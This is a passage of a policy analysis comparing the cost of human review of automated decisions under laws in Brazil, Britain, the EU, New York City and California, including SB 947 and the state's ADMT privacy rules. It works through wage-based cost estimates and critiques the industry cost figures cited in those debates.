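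The vetoed clause would have required the regulator to consider an organisation's size or the volume of its processing, which could have protected startups. Bolsonaro didn't explain why that was not enough. One possible reason is that the regulator did not yet exist, so investors couldn't know how lenient its rules would be. It is also unclear whether the regulator could have exempted a small company from human review or only made the duty lighter.

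Human review looks manageable for a small lender. Suppose a startup receives 10,000 loan applications a month, refuses 4,000 and gets 200 requests for review. At half an hour each, the reviews take 100 hours, which is less than one full-time job, and cost $4,595, or 46 cents per application. But the startup also has to find someone who understands its software well enough to question its decisions.

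The government had a better case for removing the human reviewer outside lending. Article 20 of the LGPD covers solely automated decisions that affect a person's "interests", including decisions that define a consumer profile, while the GDPR covers only those with legal or similarly significant effects. A company that makes millions of minor decisions might earn only ten cents on each. If one decision in a thousand led to a half-hour review, the reviews would cost 2.3 cents per decision, almost a quarter of what the company earns. Congress could have dealt with this by limiting human review to important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and insurance.

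The argument about credit risk holds only if reviewers overturn the software's correct refusals more often than they correct its mistakes, since a reviewer can also confirm a refusal. The experiments on loan officers give mixed evidence on whether they do. Lenders could respond to bad overrides by training reviewers or checking their work. Bolsonaro's point about guarantees is harder to follow. He may have meant that lenders who trusted their risk scores less would demand more collateral, but he didn't say so.

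The claim about inflation is the weakest. If a borrower keeps the whole $6,800 for a year and one refused applicant in twenty asks for a review, the cost equals about 0.01 percentage points on the interest rate. Central banks usually move their rates by at least 0.25 points at a time. Human review could matter for monetary policy only if each review took far more than half an hour, or if lenders reacted by abandoning automated lending. The government published no evidence for either.

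### What a machine can review

After the veto, companies still have to receive requests for review, run some kind of check and provide clear information about the criteria and procedure behind the decision. They save only the cost of the reviewer's time, minus the cost of whatever software does the job instead.

Software may sometimes review an automated decision well. If an applicant sends in payslips for a salary that was left out, the lender can correct her income and run the score again. A separate program that checks for common errors might find the mistake before she does. Such a check could cost a few cents and, for this kind of error, might be as accurate as a loan officer's.

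A review that runs the same software on the same data normally gives the same answer, so under the break-even rule it is worth nothing. *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas* (Sardinha, 2022) gives an example in which this would matter. A woman often buys medicine for a relative on her own credit card, and a health insurer later refuses her, probably because the purchases suggest that she is ill. The purchase records are correct, but the insurer draws the wrong conclusion from them, so she needs a reviewer who can consider her explanation and is allowed to act on it.

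A modern AI system might understand her explanation, which few automated systems could have done in 2019. But Article 20 doesn't require the insurer to use one, or even to use different software from the original. Sardinha concludes that removing the human reviewer may perpetuate unfair and discriminatory decisions, but accepts that requiring one may discourage digital business to some extent.

### Brazil since the veto

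Brazil still has no detailed rules on how companies must carry out the review. In May 2025 the ANPD published a technical note summarising 124 contributions from companies, civil-society groups, academics and public bodies. Furtado reports in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that many contributors stressed that any required human review should be more than symbolic. Several said the reviewer must be able to understand the decision and reverse it if necessary. The note is meant to inform future regulation and does not restore the right that Bolsonaro vetoed.

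Congress has also moved slowly. A senator introduced a bill to define "automated decision" in August 2019, five weeks after the veto. In November 2025, the bill was waiting for a committee to appoint a rapporteur, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4496, de 2019* (2019).

In December 2024 the Senate passed a much larger AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, that would restore the right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems. The right would depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, so companies might be able to avoid review by arguing that a person could add nothing to a sufficiently advanced system. The Chamber of Deputies also has to approve the bill and had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

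In January 2026 the European Commission decided that Brazil protects personal data adequately, so companies can send data there from the EU without further authorisation. The Commission described Brazil's rules on automated decisions as "similar" to Article 22 of the GDPR. It listed the right to request a review, the duty to explain the criteria, and the ANPD's power to audit a system for discrimination when a company withholds information as a trade secret, but it did not mention that a machine may carry out the review.

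The Commission did not treat the difference as decisive, partly because adequacy requires protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, which leaves room for differences in detail. It also expects that a company making a decision about someone whose data were collected in the EU will typically deal with that person directly, and so fall under the GDPR itself. This may protect most Europeans, but Brazilian law still differs from the GDPR on who must do the review. Maranhão, of the University of São Paulo, and a co-author argue that Brazil's approach to automated decisions is distinct from the EU's, partly because of how its legislators worded the right to review.

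### Britain allows more automation but keeps the human

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also aims to make automated decisions easier for companies, but it keeps people's right to a human reviewer. British law previously followed Article 22, which let a company leave a significant decision to software only under one of three exceptions. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and let a company rely on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

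A company that leaves such a decision to software must tell the person about it, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no human had "meaningful" involvement, so the company still has these duties if an employee merely rubber-stamps the software's refusals. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so how strict the test is depends partly on them.

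The Act could save money for companies that used prior review mainly to avoid the old restriction. In the earlier loan example, reviewing only appealed refusals, instead of every refusal in advance, would save $7.60 per application. Many lenders would save nothing, because they already relied on the contract exception and reviewed decisions only on request.

The British government, an interested party, estimated that the legislation would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That estimate covers the whole package, including digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables, so it can't be used to value the change to automated decisions alone. Campaigners such as Open Rights Group objected that the Act weakens protection against automated decisions. Their concern has a basis, because if, for example, 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, the other 95% get no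 human check.

### The EU's narrower proposal

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The proposal would keep Article 22's three exceptions but make the contract exception easier to use. That exception currently requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. European data protection authorities have read the word strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if the company could achieve the same result in a less intrusive way. A lender whose staff could read the applications might therefore struggle to use the exception.

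Under the Commission's proposal, a lender could use a solely automated decision even if a human could have made it. The proposal also rewrites the opening of Article 22, which now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new text would say that companies may make such decisions only in the three listed cases. This may matter less than it seems, since the EU Court of Justice already treats the article as a general prohibition that people don't have to invoke. People would keep the right to human intervention and the related safeguards.

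The Commission estimated that its wider digital package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Like the British figure, this estimate comes from the proposer and doesn't separate out the savings from automated decisions. The proposal would not make individual appeals cheaper. The saving from changing Article 22 would come mainly from companies that now pay people to make or check decisions because they doubt that the contract exception covers them.

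Opponents, including EDRi, see the package as weakening the GDPR. The main problem with the change to Article 22 is that the "necessary" test would restrict companies much less. Almost any company that automates a decision about a contract could say that it needs to make the decision, and it would no longer have to show that it needs to automate it. Supporters can reply that the old test made companies keep people in routine jobs without ensuring that those people examined anything.

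As of December 2026, the change is still a proposal and the present Article 22 remains in force. A Council draft appears to have dropped the restructuring. Even if the Commission's wording were adopted, people refused consumer loans in the EU could still demand human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive. That directive does not cover mortgages, so mortgage applicants would depend on Article 22, which would still provide for human intervention.

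## Employment: job applications, dismissals and California's cost dispute

An employer with one job to fill has to reject all but one applicant. Rejections therefore make up a much larger share of an employer's decisions than of a lender's, and a rule requiring a person to review every rejection would cover almost every application.

### What it costs to read every application

Suppose that 250 people apply for a job, and software scores the applications, shortlists 25 and rejects the other 225. The table shows what it would cost to have a recruiter read the applications, using the average loaded wage of $45.95 an hour in place of a recruiter's own. The number of applications, shortlist size and reading times are hypothetical, and the costs are calculated from the reading times and the wage. For example, reading 250 applications at two minutes each takes 8.3 hours and costs $383.

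| Time per application | All 250 | Only the 225 rejected | Only the 25 shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $96 | $86 | $10 |
| 2 minutes | $383 | $345 | $38 |
| 5 minutes | $957 | $862 | $96 |

Reading only the rejected applications saves a tenth of the cost of reading them all. In the loan example, where the lender refused 40% of applicants, the same restriction saved 60%. Reading only the shortlist is cheap, and most employers would do it anyway to decide whom to interview, but the reviewer can't find good applicants whom the software rejected. An employer could truthfully claim that a person reviews everyone it hires, even though nine out of ten applications go unread.

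Appeals would cost less. If one rejected applicant in twenty asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the employer would spend about $86 per opening. But an applicant who gets a form rejection usually doesn't know why, and has less information on which to base an appeal than a borrower who knows her own income.

The employer can recover some of the cost of reading applications through better hires. At the national average of $46.89 per hour worked, an employee costs about $94,000 for 2,000 hours, so spending $383 to read every application adds 0.4% to the first year's cost. If the recruiter would read the shortlist anyway, reading the rejected applications adds $345. The employer recovers that amount if, for example, one search in ten finds someone worth $5,000 more to it than the person it would otherwise have hired, for an average gain of $500 per search. At one search in twenty,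 the average gain is $250 and the employer loses money.

A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year's pay, but someone else gets the job, so applicants as a group lose much less than she does. She loses more if many employers use the same software and it rejects her every time.

The cost of review depends more on the number of applications than on the recruiter's wage. Applicants can use AI to write and send applications in bulk, and if 1,000 people apply for the same job, spending two minutes on each application costs $1,532. A recruiter with that workload may cut the time to 30 seconds each, or may look at the software's score first and go along with it. In experiments, people given biased hiring advice have followed it.

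### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, under a law it passed in 2021. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't require human review, and although candidates may ask for another selection process, the employer doesn't have to provide one.

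The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Small changes in weighting can therefore decide whether the law applies. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and experience 30%, the law covers the tool. If the employer lowers the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, the law no longer covers it, though the tool may still change who gets the job. In the earlier example, the law clearly applies because the software rejects 225 people before anyone reads their applications. The employer might avoid coverage by having a recruiter read all the applications and treat the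 score as one factor among several. Reading the 225 rejected applications for 30 seconds each would cost $86. The rules set no minimum time, so a hasty review could spare the employer an audit that might have found bias in the software.

In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office found that the city's enforcement of the law was weak. The city relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in the period the auditors examined. City officials had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

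The small number of complaints doesn't show that employers comply, because a candidate who never received a notice may not know that software scored her. The 17 cases should be treated only as potential violations, partly because it is hard to tell from a company's website how much weight its recruiters give the score. The penalties are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though they can accumulate daily.

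### The Chamber's billion-dollar estimate

California's dispute began with a much broader proposal, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would originally have let workers appeal any employment-related decision made by software. An early draft on LegiPlex gave a worker 30 days to appeal and the employer 14 business days to respond. A human reviewer had to evaluate all the evidence objectively, and the employer then had to correct a wrong decision within 21 business days.

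The best-known estimate is that this would cost California businesses $523.7 million to $1.047 billion a year. It comes from *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025), which the consultancy Encina Advisors produced for a foundation affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill.

Encina based the reviewer's pay on that of a human resources manager in California, who earned an average of $186,896 a year. Adding 30% for benefits brought this to $242,965, or $121.48 an hour over 2,000 working hours. Encina assumed that an appeal would take 6 to 12 hours, including the time to collect documents, confer with management and write to the employee, so each review would cost $729 to $1,458. If 5% of decisions were appealed, the average cost per decision would be $36 to $73.

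The total also includes employees' requests to see and correct the data that the software collected or used. Encina assumed that 2% of employees would make such a request each year and that each would take 12 to 24 hours. The costs in the table are calculated from Encina's assumptions.

| Source of cost | Cases per year | Hours per case | Annual cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals over promotions | 169,293 | 6–12 | $123–247 million | 23.6% |
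| Appeals over bonuses | 119,242 | 6–12 | $87–174 million | 16.6% |
| Data requests | 214,975 | 12–24 | $313–627 million | 59.8% |

Human review accounts for only $210 million to $421 million, about 40% of the estimated total. When CalChamber publicised the estimate, however, it attributed the "troubling, unsustainable costs" to the rules on promotions and bonuses, and mentioned data requests mainly to show how conservative the assumptions were.

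The estimate for data requests is also questionable. Encina lists COVID-19 test results, survey answers and sexual orientation among the data an employer would have to collect. The bill covered data that the decision software had collected or used, which for many systems would be far less. At Encina's hourly rate, a request costs $1,458 to $2,916. Encina also cites a widely used figure of $1,524 per request, attributed to the research firm Gartner. That figure is close to the bottom of the range and does not support the top. Many employees could already request personal data from their employers under California's privacy law, so some of the cost was not new.

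Even the full estimate looks modest per employee. Encina counted 10.7 million people working for businesses with at least 50 employees, which makes the cost $49 to $97 per employee a year. That is about 0.05% to 0.1% of the average cost of employing someone in the American private sector. A business with 50 employees would pay about $2,400 to $4,900 a year on average, though if it has only one human resources manager, a single difficult appeal could take up much of that person's week.

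### Appeals by people who were promoted

Encina based its number of promotion decisions on a survey by Nectar, a company that sells employee-recognition software, in which 31.5% of people had been promoted in the past twelve months. It multiplied this share by 10.7 million employees to get 3.39 million decisions, then assumed that 5% of those involved would appeal. Because the survey figure counts only people who were promoted, all the appeals in this calculation come from employees contesting their own promotions.

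A few promoted employees might appeal, for example because their pay rise was smaller than they expected. But most appeals would come from people who were passed over, and Encina didn't count them. Correcting this mistake could raise or lower the estimate. If two people were passed over for every promotion, there would be 6.77 million unsuccessful candidates. At the same 5% appeal rate, their appeals would cost $247 million to $494 million, twice Encina's figure for promotions. If many promotions had only one candidate, the cost could be well below Encina's figure.

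Another assumption almost certainly makes the estimate too high. Encina assumed that software made every promotion decision in businesses with 50 or more employees. It said these businesses were the most likely to use software this way, but it didn't adjust for those that don't. If software decides one promotion in four, and the rest of the calculation is right, promotion appeals would cost a quarter of what Encina estimated.

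The bonus figure has a similar problem. Encina started from 2.98 million Californians in management, business, finance and some sales jobs, and assumed that 80% were eligible for bonuses or other performance pay and, again, that software was involved in every case. According to its summary, the totals leave out businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but the calculation never removes those businesses' workers from the 2.98 million. If those workers hold 41% of these jobs, as they do of all jobs, the number of appeals over bonuses should fall from 119,242 to about 70,000.

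### Other wages, hours and appeal rates

Encina's estimate of $729 for a six-hour appeal applies a manager's rate to every hour, though Encina described the people doing the work as "HR staff". A senior reviewer may be worth that rate because she needs the authority to reverse a decision, but she doesn't need to collect the documents herself. If she spends one hour deciding, and an employee on the average loaded wage spends five hours preparing the file, the appeal costs $351 ($121.48 + 5 × $45.95), less than half of Encina's estimate.

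The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7* (2025) used a lower rate, but to illustrate what the bill might cost state agencies. It assumed about $150,000 a year in salary and benefits for each additional employee, or $75 an hour over 2,000 hours. All costs in the next table are calculated and cover appeals only. They keep Encina's flawed figure of 5.77 million promotion and bonus decisions so that only the wage, the hours and the appeal rate change.

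| Hourly cost | Hours per appeal | Appeal rate | Cost per review | Cost per decision | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $121.48 (Encina) | 12 | 5% | $1,458 | $73 | $421 million |
| $121.48 (Encina) | 6 | 5% | $729 | $36 | $210 million |
| $75 (committee) | 6 | 5% | $450 | $22.50 | $130 million |
| $45.95 (average) | 6 | 5% | $276 | $14 | $80 million |
| $75 (committee) | 2 | 5% | $150 | $7.50 | $43 million |
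| $75 (committee) | 2 | 1% | $150 | $1.50 | $9 million |
| $75 (committee) | 12 | 20% | $900 | $180 | $1,039 million |

The results range from $9 million to over $1 billion, though none of the assumptions is absurd. Two hours might be enough to check whether software miscounted an employee's sales, while a dispute about whether a manager's ratings were fair could easily take twelve. The appeal rate is hardest to predict because it depends on how employees hear about the right to appeal and whether they trust the reviewer. A protection against retaliation, which SB 7 included, would make them more willing to appeal.

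Some of Encina's choices made its estimate too low. It added 30% for benefits, below the 40% used for loaded wages elsewhere, which would bring a manager's cost to $261,654 a year. Few full-time employees work 2,000 hours a year, because they take holidays and sick leave. At 1,800 hours, that manager costs $145 an hour, and a six-hour appeal costs $872. Encina also left out the cost of any lawyers an employer might consult before answering an appeal.

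The estimate doesn't count any benefits either. Under the break-even rule, a $729 review of a denied $5,000 bonus is worthwhile if at least 15 in every 100 appeals correct an error. In strict economic terms, much of the gain is a transfer from the employer to the employee, but a bonus scheme that rewards the wrong people is also a poor use of the employer's money.

### How SB 7 changed before the veto

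Legislators amended the bill four times after Encina finished its analysis on 29 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). The Chamber thought the first of these amendments, on 19 June, was unlikely to affect the cost. But by August the bill allowed workers to appeal only discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", which usually means cutting off a gig worker's access to an app. It no longer included any of the appeals that Encina had priced, and Encina had no figures for those that remained.

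Those remaining appeals would probably have cost much less. If software helped to discipline or dismiss 1% of the 10.7 million employees each year, an invented share, and 5% of those affected appealed, the reviews would cost $3.9 million at $729 per appeal. People who have lost their jobs have more reason to appeal than people who missed a bonus, but even if half of them appealed, the cost would be $39 million. These figures exclude gig workers, whom the bill also covered.

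The Assembly then removed the right of appeal and limited which data workers could request, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final bill. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips noted that the bill still required a human reviewer to look at other relevant information. The bill didn't require the reviewer to overturn the software's result if that information contradicted it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill restricted useful tools too broadly, in particular by stopping employers from using customer ratings as the software's main input, and so from using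 them to reward good employees. HR Dive reports that he expected California's forthcoming privacy regulations to deal with other parts of the bill.

None of these objections was about the cost of appeals, which legislators had removed before the bill reached Newsom. The Chamber's estimate may still have helped to build opposition to the bill or to persuade legislators to remove the appeals. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the Chamber was only one of many groups lobbying against the bill.

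### SB 947: from investigation to corroboration

McNerney introduced a new bill, SB 947, in February 2026. It dropped the earlier requirements that employers warn workers before using software and tell job applicants about it, along with the restriction on customer ratings. The bill focused on discipline and dismissal and left hiring software to other rules, including the state's privacy regulations.

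SB 947 was stricter than SB 7 in one respect. The employer could not use the software's output to punish or dismiss a worker if the human reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer couldn't corroborate it. This closed the gap Fisher Phillips had pointed out, which let an employer ignore a mistake the reviewer had found.

The bill then narrowed as it moved through the legislature. An April version would have let workers sue their employers, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 947* (2026), but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The largest late changes came on 21 August, ten days before the final vote. The table compares the July version with the enacted text, using the documents in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

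| | Version of 2 July 2026 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Workers, including independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| Reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision using the software's own data or other relevant information |
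| What the worker can request | A copy of up to 12 months of data | A "meaningful, objective description" of the data |

The change to the reviewer's task probably saves employers the most money. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for arriving late 14 times. An independent investigator might talk to the supervisor and discover that the time clock at one entrance was running 20 minutes fast. A reviewer who only has to corroborate the result can count 14 late arrivals in the same clock records and agree. This is a useful check of the software's count, but it doesn't test whether the records were right.

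The law lets the reviewer consider more than the software's data, including supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, advises that a manager "will need to review" such material. The enacted text is more lenient, because the supporting information "may include" these items and the reviewer may use the software's data instead. CDF's cautious reading may still influence employers, who have to be able to defend the dismissal later.

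The enacted law also leaves out independent contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill covered, so a Californian driver who works as one would probably get no protection from it. Yet one of the cases that legislative analysts cited in favour of the bill involved an Uber Eats driver suspended after facial-recognition software failed to identify him properly. Uber and Lyft opposed the bill, but so did dozens of trade associations and local governments, and the public documents don't show who obtained the change.

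### What supporters and employers said

Supporters argued that software was already dismissing people without a human check. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, cited a survey of managers by the website ResumeBuilder. In it, 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those let it make final decisions without human input, which would be 12% of all managers surveyed. The survey doesn't show how many of these decisions were dismissals or how many were wrong.

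Legislative analysts also described a California software developer who lost access to his office and computer because of an error in his employer's system. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the company resolved the problem. Sen. Jerry McNerney argued for human review by saying that "nobody wants to be fired by a machine," according to a news report excerpted in his office's *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on ‘robobosses’?*

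The Chamber and its allies replied that SB 947 would raise costs for employers and consumers, and that any mistake could lead to expensive litigation "for even the smallest of employers". In June they complained that McNerney had undone many of the compromises made on SB 7. They argued that SB 947 was not targeted narrowly enough at unfair automated dismissals and would discourage employers from using tools that could reduce bias.

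The complaint about litigation had some merit, because the law has no exemption for small employers and allows courts to award punitive damages and legal fees, but it was weaker once workers could no longer sue under the law themselves. The complaint about poor targeting is less convincing against the final version, which requires review only for discipline and dismissal. The law doesn't stop employers from using software to detect bias. Some might avoid such software to escape the paperwork, but the opponents didn't estimate how many would.

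Cities and other public employers also objected that their union contracts already let employees appeal disciplinary decisions, so another layer of review could duplicate work and cause confusion. The law partly addresses this, since it doesn't apply where a union contract explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A public employer that wants the waiver has to negotiate it with the union, which can ask for something in return.

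The Assembly passed the bill 53–14 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate gave final approval 28–10 the next day (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, his last day to act on the session's bills. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The politics had also changed. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom their support for any presidential campaign would depend partly on nine AI bills. He signed seven. SB 947 also answered the objections in his 2025 veto message, so it isn't possible to tell how much the pressure mattered. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the bills it had sponsored the strongest AI safeguards in the country.

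The law bars employers from relying *solely* on software when deciding to fire someone. They may still rely on it *primarily*, provided that a human corroborates the decision and the employee receives a written notice that this happened. Some accounts made the law sound stronger than it is, including ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), which described a ban on relying on AI for that decision.

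### The price of corroborating a dismissal

The law requires prior review, so the employer can't cut its costs by waiting to see who complains. The cost of each review depends mainly on whether the reviewer rechecks the software's data or investigates. At the committee's rate of $75 an hour, a 15-minute look at the clock records would cost $18.75, and a six-hour investigation with interviews would cost $450. Both times are assumptions.

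Three weeks without pay costs a full-time employee on the average wage $3,938 ($32.82 × 120 hours). If a wrongful dismissal costs that much, the quick check is worth its cost if it prevents one wrongful dismissal for every 210 checks. The investigation has to prevent one for about every nine investigations. If the employee never gets the job back and is out of work for six months, the loss is about $34,000, and the investigation has to prevent only one in 76.

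An employer has more reason to care about these mistakes than a lender has to care about wrongful refusals, because the employer loses a good employee and has to replace her. Reading 250 applications for the vacancy would alone cost $383, and hiring and training usually cost much more. A sensible employer would therefore pay for the quick check even if no law required it, but it might not pay for the full investigation if it considered the worker easy to replace.

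The duty to review also depends on the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define. An employer could argue that the software only alerted a manager to the lateness and that the manager made the decision. But in an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used software for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules, so it has a reason to record what the reviewer examined. Some employers might take the risk of recording only a name, a date and a ticked box.

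The penalty of $500 per violation, roughly the price of one six-hour investigation, gives employers little reason to do more. The Labor Commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating 285 more cases would cost it $5.1 million a year, or $17,900 each. If the office investigated 285 of 4,000 complaints and imposed one $500 penalty in each case it investigated, the average penalty would be about $36 per complaint. An employer that skipped its own six-hour investigation would save more than twelve times that average penalty, even if every affected employee complained.

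The comparison is rough because the office made these estimates before the bill stopped covering independent contractors, which may reduce the number of complaints. An employer can also commit several violations in one dismissal, for example by skipping both the human check and the notice. Employers risk more from a court case, in which a prosecutor or the Commissioner can seek punitive damages and legal fees, or an order that gives the employee her job back. Taxpayers pay to bring these cases, including about $1,000 an hour for a courtroom, and penalties offset part of the cost.

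## California and Colorado: how the duty of human review was narrowed

California's SB 947 requires human review only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. The state's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) cover most other important decisions about Californians, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Colorado has its own law on the same kinds of decision. Businesses in both states complained about the cost, and both states let them avoid some reviews. California's agency exempted decisions in which a person takes a real part, and Colorado's legislature excused companies from reviews that aren't "commercially reasonable".

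### Three choices for a Californian business

A lender in California can avoid the ADMT rules by having a qualified person examine every application. Otherwise it must either let refused applicants appeal to a person or let applicants opt out in advance and have an employee decide.

The table shows the calculated cost of each of the three choices for a lender with 10,000 applications a year. It uses the earlier figures of $20 per review and a 40% refusal rate. It also uses invented shares for appeals and opt-outs, assuming that one in twenty refused applicants appeals or that one in twenty of all applicants opts out.

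| Choice | Applications a person handles | Reviewers' cost per year | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every application | 10,000 | $200,000 | $20.00 |
| Offer an appeal | 200 | $4,000 | $0.40 |
| Offer an opt-out | 500 | $10,000 | $1.00 |

The opt-out costs more than the appeal at the same 5% rate because every applicant can use it, including those the software would have approved. Fewer people may opt out than appeal, since they have to choose before they know whether the software will refuse them, and a human decision probably takes longer. If only 1% opt out, the reviewers cost $2,000.

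With an appeal or an opt-out, the lender also has to set up the required notices and explanations, which costs money even if nobody appeals.

### An impact assessment without reviewers

The state's own estimate of the set-up cost comes from Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, which the California Privacy Protection Agency commissioned for an early draft of the rules. They assumed that a business would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days, and priced this time at a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour:

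240 hours × $91.14 = $21,874

360 hours × $91.14 = $32,810

The number of hours is largely the researchers' judgement. They had asked industry experts how long cybersecurity audits and risk assessments would take, and estimated the ADMT hours by comparison. They also didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law used such software for the purposes in the draft, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them. At the midpoint of $27,342 per business, the three results are $358 million, $715 million and $1.43 billion. Their average is the assessment's main figure, $835 million in the first year. The scenario in which every covered business uses ADMT contributes more than half of that average.

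In estimating the cost, Behnke and colleagues counted the work of testing some biometric software, writing notices, extending existing opt-out systems and answering requests for information, but no reviewer's time for hearing appeals or deciding the applications of people who opt out. They refer to the appeal to a human only as something a business has to mention in a notice. For later years they assumed 15% to 30% of the first-year cost, or $125 million to $250 million a year, without estimating how many people would appeal.

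The omission matters a great deal for some businesses. At the rates in the table, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would get 2,000 appeals. Reviewing them would cost $40,000 a year, more than the assessment's highest estimate of that lender's total first-year cost of complying with the ADMT rules. An employer that filled ten openings, each with 225 rejected applicants, would spend only about $860 on reviewing appeals at ten minutes each.

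Statewide, reviewers' time would probably have added less to the cost than the set-up work. At $20 each, $835 million would pay for about 42 million reviews, more than one for every Californian.

The assessment can also be used to calculate when a business would save money by involving a person in every decision. With the $27,342 set-up cost and appeals at 40 cents per decision, examining every case for $20 is cheaper for a business that makes fewer than about 1,400 decisions in the first year. In later years the threshold falls to between 210 and 420 decisions. If the business cuts the examination to four minutes, at $3.06, the first-year threshold rises to about 10,300 decisions. The exemption for human involvement therefore gives a fairly large business a reason to employ reviewers and hurry them, even though a review without real analysis doesn't qualify.

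### What the final rules dropped

Business groups wanted California to regulate only software that makes important decisions without a person. The 2024 draft covered significant decisions, "extensive profiling" and the use of personal information to train software. Its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) included some software that only helped a person decide. The final 2025 rules dropped profiling and training from the ADMT duties and limited the definition to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has since cited that test in asking Colorado to narrow its own (CCIA, 2026).

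The estimated cost of the whole regulatory package also fell. Behnke and colleagues had put it at an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years, or about $10 billion in total. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, from August 2025, gives $4.8 billion for the same period and the same 52,326 businesses. Both government estimates cover cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and other privacy rules as well as ADMT.

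The narrower ADMT rules can explain only part of the $5.2 billion fall. On the 2024 figures, the ADMT rules would have cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine years, or $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion in total. Even if the agency had abolished them, roughly $2 billion of the fall would have had to come from elsewhere in the package. The cybersecurity audits are the most likely source, because they made up $2.0 billion of the $3.5 billion first-year cost in the 2024 figures.

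The agency estimated the package's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, and the only benefit it quantified was a reduction in cybercrime. So these totals include neither the cost nor the benefit of human review. The agency also recorded the cost that businesses would pass on to individuals as "unknown".

### Rinehart's estimates for a broader bill

Some critics of AI regulation have published much higher figures. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the cost for most companies at $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That estimate is for AB 1018, a bill that covered more kinds of decision than the ADMT regulations and required audits and impact assessments as well as opt-outs and appeals.

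Rinehart gave the July 2025 text of the bill to four AI language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and asked each how many hours of work a company would need to comply. He multiplied those hours by wages the models selected, then discounted ten years of costs to their present value. To estimate the cost to the whole economy, he asked the models which industries the bill would cover and multiplied the cost per company by the number of businesses in each industry.

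The models' ten-year estimates ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company. Gemini's estimate used wages of $150 to $250 an hour, while Grok's used $65 to $70, even though the mix of staff in Grok's estimate would average $79.50.

The ten-year totals are also hard to reconcile with the first-year costs. The highest first-year cost in the article is $132,000, for a company that develops the software. To reach the higher ten-year total of $8.3 million, later years would have to average about seven times that amount, which seems unlikely because companies usually do most of the set-up work at the start.

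Rinehart's estimate for the whole economy is even weaker. He suggests that the total cost could reach trillions of dollars even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. But if all 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law paid $6 million each, the total would be $314 billion. He calls his estimates rough and accepts that they are sure to be higher than the actual impact.

His concern about small companies is more persuasive. He imagines a community bank that gives up automated credit scoring because compliance would cost it $3 million. Spread over ten years, that would be $150 per application for a bank with 2,000 applications a year, but 30 cents for a lender with a million. But this is mainly an argument against audits and paperwork, which cost about the same for a business of any size. Appeals cost a small bank less in total because it receives fewer of them.

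### From "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable"

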